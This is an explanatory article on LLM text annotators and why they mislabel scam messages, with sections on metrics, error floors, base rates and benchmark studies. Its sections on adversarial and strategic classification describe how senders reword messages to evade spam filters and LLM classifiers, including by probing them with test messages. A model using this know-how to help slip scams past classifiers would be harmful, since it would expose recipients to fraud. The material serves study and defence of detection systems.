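# Where LLM Annotators Fail: Scam Messages and Other Intentionally Deceptive Text

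## What an LLM annotator does and how its labels are checked

Text annotation means assigning labels from a fixed list to pieces of text. An annotator might mark a film review as positive or negative, a news story as politics or sport, or a text message as a scam or genuine. Researchers and their students, paid moderators, and crowd workers (people who do small online tasks for small payments) long did this work by hand. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a growing share of it. An LLM annotator receives a text and a set of labels and returns a label for the text.

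Companies use LLM annotators largely because they are cheaper and faster than human reviewers. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, used to measure how common policy-breaking content was by taking the majority vote of three human reviewers. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching to an LLM cut the cost more than thirtyfold and the turnaround time tenfold. The quality of the labels is often adequate too. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) cites growing evidence that well-prompted models match crowd workers on certain tasks. But scam messages, unlike most film reviews, are written to make the reader get the label wrong.

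### From guideline to label

The procedure is older than LLMs and starts with a guideline, or codebook, that defines each label, gives rules for borderline cases and includes some examples. Human annotators then learn to apply it. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), annotators marked errors in passages of text. The researchers revised their guideline over several rounds and labelled a set of examples themselves. They then gave recruits a tutorial and a qualification task, and invited back only those who scored well enough.

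Scoring an annotator means comparing its labels with reference labels, which count as correct and are also called "gold labels" or "ground truth". A reference label may come from an objective record, such as who wrote a book, or from experts. At Pinterest, specialists label a "golden set", and the company scores every other labeller, human or machine, against it. The specialists label the set again when the written policy changes, because a label that was correct under the old version can be wrong under the new one.

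Experts make mistakes as well. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises researchers to read the cases where the model and the reference label disagree, because sometimes the reference label is wrong. This is a serious worry with scams. Whether a message is a scam depends on who sent it and why, and an expert looking at a screenshot often has no record of either.

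Suppose a phone user receives this message: "Your vehicle has an unpaid toll of $6.85. Pay today to avoid a late fee", followed by a link. To label it with an LLM, a researcher turns the guideline into a prompt, the written input to the model. The prompt usually has two parts. The system prompt contains the task, the definitions and the permitted answers, such as "Scam" and "Genuine", and the user prompt contains the message.

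The model splits all of this into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token that could come next. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of these powers over all tokens. If "Scam" scored 2, "Genuine" scored 0 and all other tokens had negligible probabilities, "Scam" would get 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or about 88%. At a temperature of zero, the setting that removes most of the randomness, the model outputs the most probable token. A program then stores "Scam" in a table next to the message. Many researchers also use structured output, which restricts the reply to the permitted labels, so they don't have to extract the label from prose.

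The label is therefore the most likely continuation of the prompt, and Fang and colleagues stress that this need not be the true one. The procedure does not include checking with the toll agency. Whether the agency ever collects payment by text message is world knowledge, meaning a fact that a correct label requires but the text does not contain. The model may or may not have learned it in training.

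### Prompting and fine-tuning

The prompt just described is zero-shot because it asks for a label without giving any worked examples. A few-shot prompt adds a handful of messages with their correct labels. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues, 2026) gives two example messages. One, labelled "Scam", asks the reader to confirm bank details to keep an account active. The other, labelled "Clean", says that a statement is ready and asks the reader to log in, but a scammer could send that message word for word.

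Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The model then computes the label from text that includes this reasoning. In the version Topcuoglu and colleagues used, the model writes the best argument that the message is a scam, then the best argument that it is clean, and then chooses between them, answering "Uncertain" if they seem about equally convincing. A prompt can also supply outside information, such as a list of common warning signs or a safety rating for each link.

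Unlike these techniques, fine-tuning changes the model itself. It continues the model's training on labelled examples of the task, which adjusts its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Topcuoglu and colleagues fine-tuned two small LLMs on up to 400 examples per label. They did the same with BERT, Google's 2018 language model, which is much smaller and can classify text but does not generate it.

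A researcher who tries twenty prompts on the same labelled messages and reports the best score will usually overstate how well that prompt works, because it came first partly by luck. Fang and colleagues therefore divide the labelled data. Researchers write and revise prompts on 10–20% of it, choose among the finished prompts on another 40–60%, and test the chosen prompt once on the 20–30% they have not yet used. They also recommend deciding in advance how much agreement with the reference would be enough for the intended use.

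### Scoring the labels

Imagine that an annotator has labelled 200 messages, 100 of them scams and 100 genuine according to the reference labels. The numbers are invented.

| Reference label | Annotator: "scam" | Annotator: "genuine" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Genuine | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

Recall is the share of actual scams that the annotator labels as scams, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The 20 it missed are false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine messages that it wrongly labels as scams, here 10 of 100, or 10%. Precision is the share of messages labelled as scams that really are scams, here 80 of 90, or about 89%. Precision would be lower in an ordinary inbox because scams make up a smaller share of the messages there. That share is called the base rate. Many papers combine precision and recall in a single number, F1,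 which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is about 84%.

Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, which here is 170 of 200, or 85%. It is the easiest measure to understand, but it can be misleading when scams are rare. If only 5 of the 200 messages were scams, an annotator that labeled every message genuine would be 97.5% accurate without catching a single scam.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. Its formula is κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In the table, p_o is 0.85. If the annotator had assigned its 90 "scam" and 110 "genuine" labels at random, half of each would have matched the reference on average, so p_e is 0.5. Kappa is 0.35 / 0.5, or 0.7, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The annotator that called everything genuine would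 get a kappa of 0.

Kappa can also compare two annotators with each other, without a reference label. Tian and colleagues measure what they call reliability this way, and measure correctness separately, against the golden set. Annotators who agree with one another but not with the golden set have probably all misread the policy in the same way. With scams, the message may instead have fooled all of them.

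Studies with a third label, such as "Uncertain", also need a way to average scores across labels. Micro-averaging pools all the decisions before computing a score. When each message gets exactly one label, micro-averaged precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy. Macro-averaging computes a score for each label and takes the mean, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Under either method, a scam that the annotator marks "Uncertain" counts as a miss, although in practice a person might then review the message.

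### What the labels are for, and what an error costs

Companies and researchers use some labels only to train smaller, cheaper classifiers or to check the classifiers they already run. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation of Text Classifier* (2025) describes both uses. Consistent errors in training data are more dangerous than scattered ones, which do limited harm. For example, if the LLM annotator marks every friendly opening message as genuine, a filter trained on its labels will learn to let such messages through, and checking the filter with the same LLM will not reveal the problem.

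On a platform, a label can get a post removed or an account closed. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes the company's plan to have AI do more of the review on its platforms, including for scams, after comparing the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was doing about half of the company's content review by June. A false negative lets a scammer keep operating, while a false positive can close an innocent person's account, and how bad that is depends on the appeal. Meta promises on its page that people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, but *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that users could often appeal only to more AI. In November, Meta employees complained that the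 systems were removing posts they should have left up, according to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Meta replied that its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people do. These complaints concern moderation in general and do not show how often Meta's systems mislabel scams.

Tian and colleagues wrote two kinds of prompt for some of their models, one to keep the false-positive rate as low as possible and one to balance false positives against false negatives. A platform can then choose based on which error is worse for it.

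Social scientists use the labels as data, so labeling errors can lead them to wrong conclusions. Fang and colleagues distinguish random errors, which typically make real relationships look weaker than they are, from systematic errors, which can bias a result however large the sample. If a researcher is studying whether romance scams are growing and the annotator misses most of them, the researcher could publish a falsely reassuring trend while reporting accuracy above 90%.

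People also paste messages into chatbots to ask whether they are scams. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) says people use ChatGPT this way millions of times a month, and OpenAI's *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* gives a figure of around 15 million messages a month. A false negative reassures the user, which helps the scammer and may cost the user their savings. A false positive may lead the user to ignore a real fraud alert from their bank. Unlike an annotator, the chatbot can ask who sent the message or advise the user to call the bank on a number they already have.

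### Difficult, deceptive and rewritten text

Text can be hard to label even when nobody meant to mislead. The guideline may be vague, people may disagree about the category, as they do with hate speech, or the text may not contain the answer. Topcuoglu and colleagues created their "Uncertain" label for messages that even expert annotators could not classify without more information, such as the sender's address. An honest message saying "your statement is ready" would be one example.

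A deceptive input is a text whose author wants the reader to form a false belief, for example that a message comes from a bank. The definition depends only on the author's aim, so a deceptive input can be easy to label. Almost anyone can correctly label a badly spelled announcement that the reader has won a lottery they never entered.

An adversarial rewrite is a deceptive text that someone has changed so that a classifier mislabels it, while its purpose is meant to stay the same. The rewriter may be a scammer or a researcher running a test. The toll message would become an adversarial rewrite if someone reworded it until a filter passed it and it still sent drivers to the same fake payment page. One has to check that the purpose is unchanged, because if the rewrite no longer asks for anything, the label "genuine" may be correct.

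In real messages the boundary is unclear. OpenAI observes that scammers whose accounts it closes very often return with some of their behaviour changed, probably to escape detection. But a scammer can get past a blocklist by changing only a phone number or link, and a reader who has only the text usually cannot tell whether its wording was chosen to evade a filter. A model's score on ambiguous messages is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles deceptive ones, and its score on deceptive messages collected in the wild does not show how well it would do if someone deliberately rewrote them.

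### Click-based and reply-based scams

*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (Lu, Medeiros et al., 2026) sorts mobile messaging scams by what the first message is meant to achieve. In a click-based scam, the sender tries to get the reader to follow a link at once. The toll message is an example, and others imitate banks, postal services, online shops or prize draws. The link typically leads to a page that collects passwords or card details, or installs harmful software.

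A reply-based scam opens with a harmless-looking message and builds trust through conversation. For example, a scammer might text, "Hi Dana, are we still on for tennis on Saturday?" When the recipient replies that they aren't Dana, the scammer strikes up a friendly conversation. The request for money or personal information may come after a long exchange. Lu and colleagues include wrong-number scams like this one, romance scams, and fake job offers in this group, and they caution that the categories can overlap.

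OpenAI divides a typical scam into a "ping" (the first contact), a "zing" (an appeal to excitement or panic) and a "sting" (the taking of money or information). The toll message has all three in two sentences and a link, so an annotator can judge it by the false claim, the deadline and the demand for payment. The tennis message is only a ping. Someone who had really mistyped a number could have sent the same words, so the correct label depends on what the sender intends to do next. So it matters a good deal whether a study gives its annotators only the opening message or the whole conversation.

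## Why deceptive messages are harder to label

The label "scam" depends on the sender's aim, so a message can be a scam without stating anything false. *Knowledge and Capabilities that Non-Expert Users Bring to Phishing Detection* (Wash, Nthala and Rader, 2021) defines a phishing email as one that pretends to be something it is not in order to get the reader to act. The definition includes emails that mislead only by omission. The tennis message contains no claim that an annotator could check.

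Honest messages can be full of mistakes. *Thanks FedEx, This is Why we Keep Getting Phished* (Hunt, 2024) describes a genuine text message that demanded duty and tax on a FedEx parcel. The message got the company's name slightly wrong, gave a shipment number identical to the sum owed, named no currency and linked to a site that did not belong to FedEx. In a poll Hunt ran, 87% of more than 4,000 voters judged it suspicious. An annotator that only checked facts would pass the tennis message and might well flag this one.

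### The sender adapts to the classifier

Most machine learning assumes that a classifier will be used on messages like those it was tested on. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) drops that assumption and describes spam filtering as a game between two players, Classifier and Adversary. Adversary can alter malicious messages before Classifier labels them, but cannot alter innocent ones. Classifier loses a little when spam gets through and much more when it blocks genuine mail. Adversary gains when spam gets through but loses something with every change, so it looks for the successful disguise with the smallest loss and uses it only if that loss is less than the gain. For example, a spammer will not edit an advertisement so heavily that it no longer helps to sell the product.

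The filter in their experiments was naive Bayes, then the standard method. It gives each word a weight, the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in genuine mail. It then adds up the weights in a message and labels it spam if the total passes a threshold. Because only the total matters, a spammer can keep the sales pitch and offset it by adding words typical of genuine mail.

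Dalvi and colleagues tested a spam filter against a simulated adversary, using 481 spam messages and 2,412 genuine ones from a linguistics mailing list. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered. It missed all 481 when the adversary could add up to 20 words to each, and 408 when the adversary could only swap words for synonyms. The number of false positives barely changed because the adversary did not alter the genuine messages.

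The researchers then modified the filter to estimate, for each innocent-looking message, how likely it was that an adversary had produced it by disguising spam. The modified filter missed only 93 of the diluted messages and blocked no genuine mail. But when the filter and the adversary kept adapting to each other, the word-adding strategy never stabilized. Words that disguised spam in one round became suspicious in the next, so the adversary dropped them, and a round later they worked again.

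Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, objected that the countermove depended on an attacker who knows everything about the filter except that it has changed. Using real mail that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate, they trained two filters on 500,000 messages from before May 2004 and tested them on 10,000 from the first week of that month. One was a naive Bayes filter. The other, a maximum entropy filter, also adds up word weights but sets them specifically to separate spam from legitimate mail. At the same false-positive rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages, so anyone choosing by test score would have picked it.

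It was also easier to defeat when an attacker could send test messages and see the verdicts. Such an attacker needed to add about 9 words to get half of the blocked spam past it, against 29 for naive Bayes. Without feedback, attackers needed 149 words for it and 112 for naive Bayes. The only defence Lowd and Meek found effective was to retrain the filters often on the altered messages, which brought both back to roughly their original performance. They concluded that nobody can know a filter's true effectiveness until it is in use.

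*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem in a general form. A player called Jury publishes a classifier *f*, which accepts an input (+1) or rejects it (−1). A second player, Contestant, may change an input *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), and picks the *y* that maximizes *f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*). Moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so Contestant changes a rejected input whenever some accepted version costs less than 2. Δ(*x*) is the version Contestant submits, and *h*(*x*) is the correct label of the original. An ordinary test measures how often *f*(*x*) = *h*(*x*), but in use the classifier receives Δ(*x*), so its accuracy is how often *f*(Δ(*x*)) = *h*(*x*).

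Accuracy on a fixed test set therefore does not carry over to new messages. Δ depends on *f*, so messages collected before *f* existed cannot include the ones that senders will write in response to it. Dalvi and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary concept drift, in which the data change for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Fawcett (2004), in *“In vivo” Spam Filtering*, complained that researchers generally treated spam as a static text-classification problem.

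Jury can do better by planning for the response. Suppose a school notices that children from homes with more than 50 books do well, and each extra book costs a family 0.1. If the school publishes a cut-off of 50, a family with 35 books will buy 15 more for 1.5 and get in. If it publishes a cut-off of 70, only families that started with more than 50 will find it worth buying enough to qualify. But a family with 51 books must then buy 19 more, much as an honest courier may have to reword its messages to get past a strict filter. Hardt and colleagues proved that efficient near-optimal methods exist when costs have a simple structure, like the fixed cost per book here. For costs in general, even approximating the best classifier closely is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the game as one case of a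 wider problem, in which publishing a prediction changes the data it is about, and also describes finding the best answer as intractable.

How much a spammer loses by changing a signal also indicates whether that signal will last. Hardt and colleagues used 7,076 posts from Apontador, a Brazilian site for local recommendations, half of them spam. They gave each change a penalty based on what a spammer would lose from it. Removing a link or a phone number has a high penalty because the post then no longer serves its purpose, while changing the post's length has a low one. In simulations, a classifier built around these penalties beat a standard one even when spammers adapted only slightly and the researchers had got the penalties partly wrong.

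By the same reasoning, the toll scammer can reword everything but must keep some way for the driver to pay. The sender of the tennis message needs only a reply and can leave out every warning sign without weakening the scam. Adaptation should therefore reduce label accuracy more for the opening messages of reply-based scams than for click-based ones. It should also lower recall, with little change in the false-positive rate. The theory does not predict how far recall would fall for an LLM annotator. The filters of 2004 counted words regardless of order, whereas an LLM may detect that a passage does not belong.

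Keeping the classifier secret provides limited protection. Hardt and colleagues note that information about it leaks and that outsiders can often learn its rules from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) adds that a designer who hides a classifier no longer knows what senders believe about it, and can make mistakes by assuming that they respond as if they had seen it. A sender may not know an LLM annotator's prompt but can often buy access to the model.

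### The text may not settle the label

Even a fraudster who never adapts can be impossible to identify from the text. Suppose 100 people receive the same email: "Your parcel is waiting. Please pay the £2.99 fee to release it." Fraudsters sent 70 of the copies and a real courier sent 30. A labeller that sees only the text cannot tell the copies apart. Labelling them all "scam" produces 30 errors, and labelling them all "genuine" produces 70. Answering "scam" at random 70% of the time would produce 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 42 errors on average, which is still worse than always answering "scam".

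The general rule follows from the same comparison. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a message with text *x* is a scam. A labeller that answers "scam" errs with probability 1 − *p*(*x*), and one that answers "genuine" errs with probability *p*(*x*). The best it can do is choose the smaller of the two each time. Averaged over all messages, the lowest possible error rate is

E[min(*p*(*x*), 1 − *p*(*x*))],

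where E stands for the average. Statisticians call this the Bayes error. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, trace the formula to work from 1968. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) recommends it as a way to tell a weak model from a hard task. For the parcel email the floor is 30%. If such emails made up a tenth of a collection and every other message were clear-cut, the floor for the whole collection would be 3%.

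More information can lower the floor. Suppose the labeller also sees the sender's domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign), and the copies divide as follows, again with invented numbers.

| Sender's domain | Sent by fraudsters | Sent by the courier | Best label | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 63 | 3 | Scam | 3 |
| The courier's own | 7 | 27 | Genuine | 7 |

The floor drops from 30% to 10% but not to zero, because a few fraudsters write from the real domain and the courier sometimes writes from a strange one. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) searched 113 million emails from 92 organisations and found hundreds of phishing emails that criminals had sent from employees' hijacked accounts. In those cases the real address misleads the labeller. The genuine FedEx message illustrates the reverse, since its link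 led to BPOINT, an Australian bank's payment service. The 87% who distrusted the message may even have given the best available answer. If most texts like it come from fraudsters, a perfect text-only labeller would also have wrongly called it a scam.

Reference labels can hide the errors that no annotator can avoid when judging from the text alone. A panel of experts who saw only the text of the parcel email would probably label all 100 copies as scams. An annotator that did the same would score 100% against the panel's labels but 70% against the true ones. A high benchmark score on messages like these may therefore mean only that the annotator and the experts make the same guesses. Topcuoglu and colleagues' annotators marked 802 of 2,742 messages "Uncertain", which at least keeps such cases visible.

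The floor is hard to measure for a real collection. Ushio and colleagues study a method that averages min(*p*, 1 − *p*) over a sample, but it needs the probabilities as input. One option is to have many people label each item and use the share who choose each label, but the result then depends on what those people saw. The labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, effectively date from before its makers shrank the images. Later annotators labelled the shrunken versions, and their disagreements implied a floor above the error rate that a good model had achieved, which is impossible if both figures refer to the same task.

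Asking an LLM how confident it is can also fail when the model gives every message the same confidence. If 70% of the messages in a set are scams and the model answers "70%" every time, its confidence matches the frequency of scams perfectly. The method would then put the floor at 30%, even if any careful reader could tell every scam from every genuine message.

If the error floor accounts for most of an annotator's errors, larger models and better prompts should eventually stop helping, but extra information about the sender should still help. An error rate below a credible estimate of the floor is suspicious. Ushio and colleagues suggest that such a model may have been trained on the test data.

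### World knowledge

The floor describes a labeller that makes the best possible use of the text. Real labellers lack much of the relevant knowledge and make further errors. The floor for the toll message is zero if the agency never asks for payment by text, but a labeller that does not know this can still mislabel the message. How to correct the error depends on the kind of fact the labeller is missing.

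Much of the relevant knowledge is public information about how institutions behave. One person surveyed by Wash and colleagues dismissed an email because it came from the Social Security "bureau" instead of the Social Security Administration. Training data drawn from a large part of the web will contain the correct name many times, and may also include banks' own pages about what they never ask for. Errors caused by missing this kind of knowledge should become rarer as models improve.

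A model cannot have learned about events after its training data ends. When a city introduces a toll, a government announces a rebate, or a courier changes its payment company, fraudsters can imitate the new arrangement within days. Without current information, an LLM annotator might label the imitation legitimate, or it might label a real message a scam because the arrangement is missing from its training data. Errors should be more common on schemes that appeared after the model's training than on older ones, unless someone adds the news to the prompt or lets the model search for it. A test that uses only old messages cannot reveal this problem, and the training data may include some of those messages and discussions of them.

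Recognising a scam can require local knowledge. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of Mobile Money Scan Messages in Ghana* (2026) describes 220 text messages about mobile money, which people send and receive through their phone accounts. The scams include fake reversals, threats to block the reader's SIM card, and messages from people posing as payment agents. The genuine messages include transaction alerts and fraud warnings from MTN MoMo, Vodafone Cash and AirtelTigo Money. Ghanaian customers see real alerts regularly and can compare a fake with them. A human or machine annotator that has rarely seen a real alert must rely on general signs such as urgency, which genuine fraud warnings can share. Similarly, many Australians know BPOINT, but most other people don't. LLM annotators would probably do worse in countries and languages that their training data covers thinly, even on scams that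 local people find obvious.

Other facts are known only to the recipient, such as whether they are expecting a parcel or have an account with the bank named in the message. Wash and colleagues asked 297 Americans without technical expertise to recall one suspicious email each. Of the emails, 95% had arrived unexpectedly, and only 12% of the respondents had dealt with the sender before. One respondent spotted a fake bill at once because the company it named was a customer ("a company that pays us, we don't pay them"), which nobody could have known from the email alone.

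The 95% figure is based on emails that respondents remembered coming to suspect, so it leaves out any that fooled them completely. The survey also does not show how many genuine emails arrive unexpectedly, and unexpectedness is a useful signal only if that share is much lower than 95%. Still, experts rely on the same sort of context. Wash (2020), in *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails*, interviewed 21 IT specialists about phishing emails they had caught in their own inboxes. They first tried to make sense of the email and relate it to other things in their lives. They became suspicious and looked for technical evidence only after several details seemed wrong.

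Hunt's case also depended on private information. The FedEx website had nothing about the charge, and the telephone menus didn't lead to an answer. Hunt got the answer three days after the first text message, from an email with the invoice for his own order attached. Training would not give an LLM annotator the contents of that order. When an annotator sees only the message, errors caused by missing such facts are part of the error floor, and the only remedy is for someone to supply the facts.

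### Scams are a small share of messages

The last difficulty arises even if an annotator's recall and false-positive rate never change. Suppose its recall is 95% and its false-positive rate is 5%. On a balanced test of 2,000 messages, it flags 950 scams and 50 genuine messages, so its precision is 95%.

Now give it 10,000 messages of which 1% are scams. It catches 95 of the 100 scams. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 genuine messages, which is 495. Precision is 95 / (95 + 495), or about 16%, so roughly five out of six warnings are false. In general, with *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate,

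precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The table applies this to 100,000 messages at different base rates.

| Scams among all messages | Scams caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

At a base rate of 1%, catching every scam would raise precision only to about 17%. To get precision back to 95%, the annotator would have to cut its false-positive rate from one in 20 to about one in 2,000.

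*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about software that detects break-ins on computer networks. In its example, a small network produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected that operators who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore every alarm.

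Email detectors have reached false-positive rates that low. Ho and colleagues report fewer than four false positives per million emails. *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise* (Cidon, Gavish and colleagues, 2019) reports a false-positive rate below one in five million and a precision of 98.2% for a detector of emails that impersonate colleagues or business contacts to commit fraud. A test set of a few hundred messages is too small to confirm such a rate. An annotator that made no mistakes on 100 genuine messages could still have a false-positive rate of 1%, which would be far too high for an inbox.

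Researchers often fill their test sets with scams to have enough to study. In the Ghanaian collection, 140 of the 220 messages (63.6%) are scams. The imaginary annotator above would have a precision of about 97% there. That figure is correct for the collection, but it is little help in estimating precision on a phone where nearly all messages are genuine.

The base rate can also change which label is best for a given message. Suppose some wording is ten times as common in scams as in genuine messages. If half of all messages are scams, a message with that wording has a 10/11 probability of being a scam, or about 91%. If only 1% are scams, the odds are 10 to 99, and the probability is about 9%. An annotator that minimizes errors should answer "scam" in the first case and "genuine" in the second. The prompt seldom contains the base rate, so an annotator tuned on a balanced set will tend to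 flag too many genuine messages in an ordinary inbox. Scams are probably more common among messages that people paste into a chatbot because they look suspicious, so more of the same annotator's flags would be correct there.

Whether the annotator should answer "scam" also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If blocking a genuine message is ten times as bad as missing a scam, it should answer "scam" only when the probability exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. It should therefore pass the parcel email, although 70% of the copies come from fraudsters. Dalvi and colleagues saw a mild version of this trade-off on unaltered mail. When they raised the penalty for blocking a genuine email from 10 to 1,000 times the penalty for missing spam, missed spam messages rose from 94 to 165 and blocked genuine emails fell from two to one.

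### Would a human annotator do any better?

The error floor applies to people as much as to machines. A moderator who sees only the parcel email will mislabel at least 30 of the 100 copies, however experienced they are. The base-rate arithmetic is also the same whoever does the labelling, because it uses only recall, the false-positive rate and the share of scams. People are not especially good at allowing for base rates, either. Axelsson's paper gives the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, which Axelsson admits to finding surprising.

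The recipient of a message may know private facts that help to label it, such as whether they are expecting a parcel. A hired annotator knows no more about these facts than an LLM does. A study that compares an LLM reading isolated messages with people judging their own mail therefore partly measures the difference in what they know. To find out which judges messages better, researchers would have to give both the same information.

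Either human annotators or LLMs could have the advantage in public knowledge. A Ghanaian annotator may recognise a fake mobile-money alert that a model misses, while the model's training data may cover the billing practices of companies the annotator has never heard of. People can also learn about a scheme that appeared last week and look up an unfamiliar company, but a crowd worker with a few seconds per message might not. An LLM with a search tool could do the same checks.

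Scammers adapt to people as well. They write primarily to persuade a human reader, and a message that gets past a filter earns them nothing if its recipient finds it absurd. But an LLM annotator gives them a more uniform target. Human annotators differ, so wording that misleads one may not mislead the next. If a platform sends every message through the same model and prompt, a rewrite that works once will probably work many times. Lowd and Meek similarly reasoned that sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million spam emails past a filter, whereas even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

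## What ordinary labelling benchmarks show

A benchmark is a fixed set of texts with reference labels that researchers use to score annotators. Most of the evidence about LLM annotators comes from benchmarks of tweets, news stories and speeches, where the annotator only has to apply a guideline and nobody is trying to fool the annotator. Phishing benchmarks contain deceptive messages, but the senders had not adapted them to the model being tested.

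### ChatGPT and crowd workers

In an early and much-cited comparison, *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) found that gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then behind ChatGPT, labelled text better than workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. Both used the same codebook to label 6,183 tweets and newspaper articles, most of them about content moderation. They had to decide whether a text was relevant, which of six topics it concerned, what position it took on a US internet law, and how it framed the issue.

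ChatGPT's accuracy was on average about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers'. Each label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the MTurk price. Its absolute accuracy was more modest. On the relevance task, which has two possible answers, it was right for 83% of tweets by members of Congress, 81% of news articles and 70% of tweets about content moderation from 2020 and 2021. On similar tweets from January 2023, it was right for 59%. The researchers added the 2023 sample to check whether ChatGPT was recalling texts from its training data. They attributed the low score mainly to tweets about the suspension of particular users, for which the prompt gave no example, and did not think memorization was a major issue.

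Accuracy here meant agreement with trained political science students, counting only texts that both students had labelled the same way. ChatGPT did better on tasks where the students agreed more often, so leaving out the disputed texts probably raised its score. The crowd workers were also a fairly weak comparison group. Two of them agreed on a label 56% of the time, compared with 79% for two students. *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs* (Liu, 2023) cites a test by the labelling company Toloka in which well-trained workers classified reviews as positive or negative with 95.3% accuracy, compared with 93% for GPT-4. The 2023 comparison with MTurk workers on these tasks therefore does not extend to human annotators in general.

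Two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label at least 91% of the time. The students agreed with each other less often, but ChatGPT may have been repeating its own mistakes.

### Accuracy depends on the task

In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Pangakis and Wolken (2024) used GPT-4 to repeat 27 annotation tasks from 11 social-science datasets. GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen the data, which was password-protected or came directly from the original researchers. For each task, they refined the prompt on 250 texts and then scored GPT-4 on 1,000 others.

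Across the 27 tasks, the median accuracy was 85% and the median F1 was 0.71. On nine tasks, precision or recall was below 0.5, meaning that most of the texts GPT-4 put in the category did not belong there or that it missed most of those that did. Even within one dataset, a collection of political speeches, F1 was 0.81 for one task and 0.26 for another. The lowest accuracy on any task was 67%, but the lowest F1 was 0.06. GPT-4 also tended to apply labels too freely, with recall higher than precision on 20 tasks.

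Refining the prompts helped only a little. BERT, the small 2018 model, beat GPT-4 on 10 of the 14 tasks with 1,000 human-labelled examples to fine-tune it on. GPT-4 did well on tasks that resembled summarizing and worse where the label depended on nuanced cultural knowledge or the context of a conversation, although Pangakis and Wolken were not certain why. An annotator has to draw on the same kind of knowledge or context to label the opening message of a reply-based scam.

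### How labelling errors change research conclusions

A fairly accurate annotator can still lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 tasks taken from published social science. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and checked whether each LLM-based conclusion matched the one from the original labels.

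About 31% of conclusions were wrong with the best models and about half with the smallest. Missing a real effect was more common than finding a false one. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology and framing with some models and prompts. It was highest, close to 70%, when the p-value was near 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A researcher who used LLM labels and found scams slightly more common on one platform than another would have a borderline result of this kind.

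No prompt wording was reliably better than the others, and the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in whether a conclusion was wrong. Careful prompt-writing therefore gives little protection against wrong conclusions. But anyone who runs many versions and reports one can usually get the result they want. By choosing among the tested models and a handful of paraphrased prompts, a dishonest researcher could have produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses with no true effect. A set of 100 human labels on its own avoided false positives better than large numbers of LLM labels did. Its error rate was about 10%, against 30–40% when Baumann and colleagues mixed human and LLM labels without a statistical correction.

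### Confident errors

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested whether a clearer definition or a few examples would correct a model's labelling mistakes. They used nine models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, and mainly datasets of toxic comments. Each model first labelled comments given only the category's name, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers then added the dataset's own definition, four labelled examples, or both, and tried software that selects examples automatically.

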